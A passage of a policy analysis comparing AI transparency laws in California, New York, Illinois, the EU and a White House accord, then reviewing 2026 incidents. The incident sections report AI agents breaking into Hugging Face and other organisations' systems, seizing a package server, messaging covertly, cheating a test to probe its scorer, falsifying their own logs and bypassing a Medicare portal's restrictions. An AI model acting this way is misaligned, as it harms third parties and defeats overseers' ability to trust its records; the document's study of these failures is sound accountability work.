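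New York will also require large developers to file a statement with their addresses and major owners, and the office to publish a list of those that have filed. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to publish or report, and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens have no right to sue.

The office's first annual report is due from 1 January 2028, again with anonymized and aggregated figures on incidents. The office can also make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical incident. Of the three states, New York may therefore have the easiest way to increase what the public sees, because it could do so without passing another law. It could instead use the same power to increase confidential reporting.

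### What Illinois's audits will make public

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent check that the other two laws lack. Dougherty reports that it was the first law in the country to require annual third-party audits. The law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

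The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

The audit examines whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and public reports, including by following its own framework. It doesn't evaluate the model's safety, so a company with a dangerous model could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. But the same section forbids misleading statements and unnecessary redactions. Since the auditor can read the unredacted versions of the public documents, it could find that a company had summarized a test dishonestly or redacted something only because it was embarrassing.

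The auditor's report must cover any material departures from the rules, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the full report. The auditor has no right to publish its own version, and the developer can impose confidentiality rules, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

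According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer redacts the report before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even if officials ask for access, the law entitles them only to a version with permitted redactions. If the company redacted a paragraph criticizing its other redactions, the state would receive the same redacted text as the public, along with the company's explanation for the redaction. Officials might obtain the original through a lawsuit. The law allows for the possibility that they could hold unredacted audit reports by exempting those reports, along with the auditor's notes and working papers, from public-records requests.

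Even with these gaps, the published audit should be useful. Readers of a company's framework can now only guess whether staff follow it. An audit could show that a company skipped an evaluation its own rules required, and the company could not easily claim that this fact alone was a trade secret. Illinois also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which should help researchers compare companies.

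The other confidential channels are similar to New York's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and send the emergency agency their assessments of the risks from internal use. Both kinds of report are exempt from public-records requests. The maximum penalties are also $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they apply to a company that fails to arrange an audit.

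### California's rules for auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about AI audits on 9 September 2026, but neither requires companies to publish an audit. CIO Dive describes the bills as a framework for independent evaluation and auditing of AI models. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote one of the bills, presented that bill as proof that California was taking the lead on assessing AI's risks.

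SB 813 creates a category of state-designated auditors called independent verification organizations. According to the text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop and publish the criteria for designation. Each organization must then report every year to that agency and the Legislature, summarizing its standards and methods and describing relevant changes in its governance or funding. The report need not include audit results, and the organization may redact it on much the same grounds as companies can use under SB 53.

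The law also expressly does not require anyone to hire such an organization, but it offers a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. A company may therefore want an audit it can show to a judge without wanting to show it to anyone else.

The companion bill sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors will be able to offer or conduct the audits it covers. The state will publish information about the auditors, and people will be able to report misconduct. The audit report goes to the company that was examined, so Californians may be able to look up who audits AI companies and how, but not read what the auditors found.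 An Illinois audit of the same company would still be public in redacted form, because Illinois requires it.

### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act gives officials much more evidence than the state laws do. Its strictest duties apply to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These companies must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They must publish a summary of their training data, but need not publish evaluation results.

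The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the code, a company gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report sets out the company's risk assessment and safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the evaluations, and any outside evaluators' reports that confidentiality agreements allow the company to share. The company can redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it. In the water-pump example, officials would therefore have a good chance of learning about the 14 successful attacks.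 They might also see a transcript with the deleted logs, though a small random sample could easily miss it.

A company that has signed the code has to publish a summary of its Model Report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. Anthropic relied on its earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5 in its reasoning about Claude Opus 5, and a company might make a similar argument for this exemption.

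Companies and their critics could disagree about when publication is "necessary" to reduce a risk. A company could reasonably say that the AI Office already has the full report and that outsiders can add little. A critic could reply that independent researchers often find mistakes that officials miss. The code lets the company judge first, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary for every new frontier model. When a company operates in both places, the Californian rule may give European readers more information than the European one, since anybody can read a document on the company's website.

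Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and other authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information that they obtain while enforcing the Act. It also protects inspections and national security interests. People can request documents from EU institutions under a separate regulation, which has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. Those two exceptions do not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A European requester can therefore argue that the public interest outweighs them, whereas California's exemption for incident reports contains no such test.

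The Commission can require companies to provide information they have not volunteered. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it made binding requests for information that month. In each request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The Act does not require the Commission to publish the company's answer, which falls under the confidentiality rule.

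A company that breaches its main duties, ignores a binding request, or supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself in some circumstances, and can ultimately restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. This puts it in a stronger position than AISI or CAISI, which depend on voluntary access. Because companies report to the Commission privately, the public has to trust it to use these powers well.

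### The White House accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, although the company has an agreement with CAISI to test its models.

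Under the one-page accord, each company is to have internal controls on its models, plus an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator to check whether those controls work. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure that the company fixes any problems. None of these four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the measures are meant to give customers and the public greater confidence in AI systems. An audit that only directors read is a poor way to do this, though it could still improve safety. Directors can question and dismiss executives, which makes the committee a forum in Bovens's sense. An auditor might also write more frankly in a report that competitors and journalists won't see. But directors also have a duty to the company,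 which could conflict with acting on a finding that would delay a profitable model.

Outsiders would struggle to interpret even a published result, because the companies have not yet agreed what an auditor should test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies have instead agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. Until those standards exist, two companies could each announce a clean audit even if their auditors tested different things.

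The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It assigns no agency to check compliance and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord allows for its measures to become law later, and a legislature that enacted them could add a duty to publish.

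A company that claimed to have passed an audit it had failed could still face a penalty in California under SB 53's existing ban on misleading statements. It could avoid that risk by saying nothing about the result.

### The regimes by audience

| Regime | The public | Government officials | Auditors, boards and audited companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; summary of catastrophic-risk assessments when a model is deployed | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | No audit required |
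| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus a list of registered developers | As in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Framework; deployment summaries; audit summary and redacted audit report | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use; the redacted audit report | The auditor reads unredacted documents; the company keeps the full audit report |
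| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Criteria for designating auditors; a registry of auditors | Yearly reports on auditors' methods | The audited company receives the audit report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of the Model Report, when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Nearly complete Model Report; incident reports; answers to binding requests | Outside evaluators may contribute to the Model Report |
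| White House accord | Nothing required | Nothing required | A board committee receives the auditor's findings |

Under the laws that cover evaluation results, the public mostly gets the company's own summary about a model it is releasing. Officials receive information in confidence about incidents and about models in use inside the company. Companies keep the full test results under the American state laws, while in the EU, much of that evidence goes to the AI Office. In all of these places, the public usually knows least about unreleased models and about incidents that companies have not chosen to announce.

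## How did the public learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

Companies announced some of the AI incidents of 2026 themselves, and the public learned of others from a victim, a government or a newspaper. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, a case with no known victim.

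| Case | Event | Company knew | Government told | Public learned, and from whom | Event to public | Company's knowledge to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown | 16 July, of the attack, from Hugging Face; 21 July, of OpenAI's part in it, from OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | April onwards | 23–24 July | Unknown | 30 July, from Anthropic | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | 6 to 7 days |
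| Gemini and three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | By late September; unclear who spoke first | At most about five months | Unknown |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister | 97 days | At least 43 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 28 September, from the Wall Street Journal | Unknown | Unknown |

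The delays run from the first intrusion, and the Medicare dates are in Australian time. That breach happened on 18 June in US time, so some accounts give the delay before OpenAI's notice as 84 days rather than 83.

### Hugging Face and the signs OpenAI missed

On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public about the attack. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led staff to odd activity linked to a hacking test called ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.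 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, but some of its staff had seen important parts of the problem much earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed around then. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

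After the server failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. OpenAI said the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the messages between agents.

About eight weeks passed between the May sighting and OpenAI's announcement. The public first heard about the early signs on 5 August, in OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, and got more detail on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated these signs as the main news in the technical report. Telling JFrog privately was sensible because it let the company work on a fix, but it could not warn the companies the agents might attack next.

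### What METR and Redwood found

Hugging Face published its own technical account in late July. Fortune (2026) concluded from it that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, jointly published one of 91 pages, by Fortune's (2026) count.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up a new message board on 8 July, they had worked out how to produce correct answers. But they expected the scoring system to check their transcripts and reject any answer reached by the wrong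 method, although OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Because the agents already had the answers when they attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

To prevent another attack, OpenAI could hide the answers better. That could deal with answer theft, but it would do little about agents that try to deceive the system marking their work.

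OpenAI's chapter on the intrusion describes how the agents moved from one computer system to the next but not how many there were. METR and Redwood estimated that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a person and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

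METR and Redwood also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which the record did not match what the agent had done. The agents had been testing ways to falsify their own logs. All the cases found were small and obvious, though METR and Redwood could not rule out better-hidden ones. This may be the most important finding in either report for future investigations, because a company that investigates its own models relies on the same logs.

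### The access behind those findings

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no fee, but the team used roughly $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models for the analysis.

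The third visit changed the result. Until then, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they looked in it for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

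OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. Using it, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably found the agents behind another six. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified records. Earlier in August, METR had offered to proceed with the smaller set if it could describe the gaps, and OpenAI had initially accepted. A report based on the smaller set could have described its limits accurately and still missed the falsified logs.

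### What they could not check

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, the day OpenAI replaced the server and erased the earlier messages. They didn't examine the May incidents or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. They also could not investigate whether the agents had attacked unrelated targets, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

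The last of these omissions leaves a large gap in accountability. METR and Redwood could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June alert. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for that explanation. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings, but METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm its claims.

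The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. They also could not analyse its training data. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data and accept OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were complete and unaltered. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in a serious incident and analyse their training data.

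The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and one played down an obviously deceptive act. METR and Redwood found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

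OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated at the top of the report that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

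METR also said that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. The report contains plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, which is a good reason to believe it. Still, investigators who need companies to invite them have some reason to soften their criticism.

### Anthropic's search and Google's admission

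OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began the search on 23 July and had found all three break-ins by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest one.

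The State of AI, a news site, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that six involved a break-in. When Anthropic published its account, it was still trying to reach one of the three victims. The other two had not noticed anything, which Chan (2026) put in the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. Anthropic did not name the victims, so journalists could not check its account with them.

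After discovering its incidents, Anthropic published about as quickly as AISI did with its August report on tests with live internet access. Most of the delay came before discovery, when nobody was looking for incidents. If OpenAI had dealt with Hugging Face in private, Anthropic might not have searched its logs that month, and at least two of the victims might still not know they were affected.

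Much less is known about the Gemini incident. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian-language article about the Australian breach, mentions that the model gained access to three real companies during a test in May. Google was at least the fourth big developer to acknowledge such an incident in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The article does not name the companies. It also does not give the date when Google discovered the break-ins, so it does not make clear how long Google kept the matter private or whether it spoke before journalists found out.

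### Medicare and the email to a public inbox

OpenAI asked an agent to research spending on medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent could not get the figures, it found a way past the restrictions on the Medicare statistics portal and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The timeline comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes them.

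The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, which it found while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. It took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, which told the public 14 days later. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* calls the gap between discovery and disclosure the most significant. That gap was also the hardest to excuse, since OpenAI already knew that its agent had entered a government system.

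OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach two weeks before it published its lessons from Hugging Face on 26 August, but Australia did not hear about the breach until two weeks after the publication. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI eventually emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told Australia's signals intelligence agency the same day, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for details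 until 22 September.

The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it then, but OpenAI's security team had known since August.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay and promised to investigate why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. The released messages show government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the affair has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

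OpenAI also disclosed more to the public after Albanese spoke. It described activity involving a state crime-mapping tool and a health reporting system, and later added a state parks service's fire records. It said its agents had not accessed individual medical or criminal records in the crime-mapping and health-reporting incidents.

### What came out through the press

The public first learned that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra from a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters relayed on 28 September. According to the report, OpenAI dropped its plans for an October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report does not specify when OpenAI ran the tests, how often the model exceeded that scope, or whether any official had seen the results.

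Cancelling a release also removes the usual reason to publish a system card and the transparency report that California requires. The public may therefore learn least about a model whose results were bad enough to stop its release.

Journalists also obtained evidence about Hugging Face that bears on the question METR and Redwood could not examine. *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes emails seen by the New York Times in which two OpenAI employees warned senior managers that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. Managers told them to move the tests along as fast as possible so that models could launch on time, and the two said that the company had not added extra precautions. The emails suggest that OpenAI had reasons for missing the early signs other than a failure to understand them, though a few emails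 can't show how it usually handled such warnings.

### Private reporting before publication, and in place of it

In three of the cases, private notice came shortly before publication. OpenAI told Hugging Face a day before its announcement, Anthropic contacted its victims three days before, and Australia had two weeks' notice. A short private stage is useful because the victim can fix the vulnerability and check for damage before the public hears about it. Australia's experience shows that a private notice achieves little if it goes to an inbox that nobody is watching closely.

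Some details have been reported only privately. Anthropic's three victims remain unnamed, as does a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where agents used a customer's account to store stolen material. Victims may have good reasons to want anonymity. The delay in disclosing the June takeover of OpenAI's package server is harder to defend. JFrog learned of the flaw on 6 July, and the public heard about the takeover 30 days later. By then, agents had found another flaw in the same software and broken into Hugging Face.

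There is no sign that a legal reporting duty prompted any of these disclosures, and a break-in that injures nobody may fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident. Chance and other companies' announcements seem to have mattered more. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it carried out after the Hugging Face attack.

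### The cases nobody can count

These five cases are a biased sample because they exclude undisclosed incidents. They cannot include a case in which a private briefing completely replaced publication, since such a case would still be secret. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. That count covers more than break-ins, but it is also limited to what METR could find out.

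An incident can stay hidden because nobody notices it or because those who notice say nothing. Of the victims whose experience is known, only Hugging Face detected the attack itself. The two organisations that Anthropic got in touch with had missed the intrusions, and so had the Australian government. When victims miss an intrusion, public disclosure depends on the developer searching the right logs. Anthropic searched the logs of its cybersecurity tests. A similar search would probably have missed the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because that agent was doing ordinary research on health spending.

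For the same reason, the delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical. An incident from May that is still secret in December already has a longer delay than any known incident, but it cannot be included in an average.

The table also cannot show which company has the worst-behaved models. OpenAI appears in it three times, which could mean that its models cause more trouble, that it runs more tests, or that it has searched harder for incidents. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A developer that had never searched this way could truthfully report that it knew of no incidents.

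## When does publishing an evaluation do harm, and what can be published safely?

A full public record of the July attack on Hugging Face would have included stolen login credentials and the steps OpenAI's agents took to break in. No responsible tester would publish these while they still worked. But an evaluation report also contains scores, judgements and descriptions of the method, and the public lost access to those too when American officials told CAISI to stop publishing. Whether officials needed to withhold everything depends on which parts of a report cause harm when published.

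### Which parts do the damage

The most obvious danger is publishing instructions that people could use to cause harm. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, warns that full openness about jailbreak tests would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". Task text and transcripts may contain working prompts, attack commands or laboratory procedures. Cutting those passages removes most of the harm, and the tester can still explain how it built the test and how many questions it asked.

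A hacking transcript can also expose a flaw in software that thousands of people still use. Withholding the transcript may not be enough, because attackers can work out where to look from the product's name alone. OpenAI withheld both when it reported Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system. Unlike the danger from a published recipe for a pathogen, this danger shrinks as users install the fix.

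Published scores can help a criminal choose a model. If a report shows that disguised requests get past one company's safeguards 40 per cent of the time and another's 5 per cent, the criminal will see that the first company's model is the one to try. AISI avoided this in 2024 by referring to models by colour instead of by name, but this also kept customers from learning which model had which results. For a model already on sale, the harm is probably modest, since a criminal can open an account and experiment.

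Publicity about an unfamiliar ability could do more damage. Thurnherr (2025) warned in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked results could steer malicious groups towards research they would not otherwise have considered promising. If so, publishing only that a model has crossed a threshold, without its score, could still do harm.

Developers can also train on published tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores meaningless. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of such leakage for about half of the 31 models they examined. Publishing the task text, the answers or transcripts that repeat them causes this harm, but publishing the scores does not. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar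 training material. NIST withholds the test data from models before testing in a programme it launched in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping questions from the public only partly solves the problem, because a tester who sends them through a company's own service reveals them to the company.

Descriptions of a model and of the tester's access can reveal trade secrets, such as the model's size or the hidden instructions the company gives it. The tester can usually omit these details with little loss, because readers don't need them to understand, for example, that a model seized a water utility's pumps in 14 of 50 runs. The fact that a test took place is sensitive only until the model is released, because competitors can infer from it that a new model is coming.

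Some companies want wider protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, but subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". Thurnherr also warned that companies with no legal duty to share information might stop doing so if an institute mishandled their secrets. This is a serious argument for caution because AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary access. Redaction cannot fully remove the risk, because a company may object to the finding itself.

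Helping rival states is the hardest harm to prevent, because they may combine many pieces of information that are harmless on their own. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office recently took its reports off its public website. A defence official gave the reason that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from such reports. A rival could likewise combine years of AI evaluations to learn which safeguards fail most often, and cutting one score from one report would barely hinder it.

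That argument is weaker for the Pentagon's older reports, which rivals could have copied long ago, and for most released American models, which rivals can rent and test themselves. It is stronger for unreleased models and for tests on secret government systems. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that Congress would have much less information for deciding how to buy weapons. He also found the timing suspicious, because the Pentagon had gutted the testing office before proposing a huge increase in spending.

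### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can find mistakes only in tests they can see. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", so current tests probably contain many mistakes. NIST published draft guidance and asked for comments. Researchers who study the reliability of AI agents responded with their findings in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which they could not have done if NIST had shown the draft only to officials.

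An agency can find some mistakes without showing its transcripts to outsiders. CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating by AI agents, and NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI found and fixed examples. Because CAISI published its lessons, other testers could look for the same problem. But an agency may be slow to look for errors that would embarrass it.

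Secrecy can also hide weak methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests because many companies' reports left out basic details. To test its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This may have improved the test, but outsiders can follow such changes only if the company documents them. Readers who know the test conditions can also tell, without seeing any questions, when a company reports only results with safeguards on.

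Defenders also need warning. McCaslin and colleagues argued that published results give others time to prepare safeguards and defensive technology, especially for open-weight models, whose release is often irreversible. Officials can privately brief ten large banks, but not every hospital, school and small water company that runs vulnerable software, because a secret shared with thousands of organisations soon leaks.

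Some critics of the American halt accept that there is a case for secrecy. In the letter his office published, Senator Budd accepted that foreign adversaries might steal technology or sabotage models, but he still wanted CAISI's findings made public. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that the June order's classified threshold moves decisions about access to AI out of open politics and into national security.

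Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that America should be able to do what AISI does, since the leading companies are American. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies left out, but while its reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether that happened or its testing was weak.

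These replies make a strong case for publishing scores, test conditions and thresholds, but none of them justifies publishing attack instructions or unfixed flaws. Several designs are meant to separate the two.

### Combined scores

A tester can put the results of several tests on a common scale and publish one combined score, which reveals no questions or methods. CAISI did something like this when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks that ranged from cybersecurity to mathematics, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

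Publishing only an average score can hide the most important result. Suppose a model's hacking score jumps from 50 to 95 while its scores on eight other tests stay the same. The average of all nine rises by only 5 points, which looks like routine progress. Publishing separate totals for hacking, biology and behaviour would avoid this and still keep the test questions private.

Readers also need to know how much chance could have affected a total score. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scored 87 might be no better. The tester can publish that range without revealing anything dangerous.

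### A redacted report with an independent reader

McCaslin and colleagues suggested a way to make redactions more trustworthy. The developer writes a complete report and removes the sensitive details from the public version. It gives those details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, which writes a statement about them for the public report. Under the proposed standard, a report loses no marks for omitting sensitive information if the developer follows this procedure.

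Their invented example of a redacted biology question shows how much information can be left in. The question asks for a way to enhance a pathogen, but black bars cover the pathogen's name and the characteristic to enhance. In the sample answer, the bars also cover the gene and four steps of the procedure, with a note that the missing steps total about 600 words. Readers also learn that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A biologist could judge roughly what the test requires, but an attacker would gain little.

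The scheme depends on the independent reader, who needs the expertise to recognise a bad redaction and the freedom to say so in public. METR and Redwood's experience at OpenAI showed that the reader may also receive an incomplete file without knowing it. In the United States, CAISSI would be the natural choice for this role, but it is unclear whether officials would let it sign a public statement in a company's report while the halt lasts.

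### Publication after a repair window

Security researchers have dealt with a similar problem in ordinary software for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details. The maker uses this fixed period, the repair window, to fix the flaw and send the fix to its customers. The researcher then publishes, usually even if the maker has missed the deadline.

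Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. If the maker issues a repair within that time, the team normally publishes 30 days after the repair, so that people have time to install it. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that passes such reports to makers, has traditionally allowed 45 days.

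In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it publicly names the affected company and product about a week after reporting a flaw, without yet giving technical details. Customers then know that a repair should be coming and when the deadline expires. An AI tester could likewise announce that it had reported a serious problem with a named model and would publish on a certain date.

Delaying publication to allow time for a repair works well for flaws that a model finds in other people's software. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way, because a company may block one wording and miss a slightly different one. The tester should therefore check the repair before publishing, and may need to withhold the prompts permanently. With an open-weight model, nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so a delay only gives defenders time to prepare.

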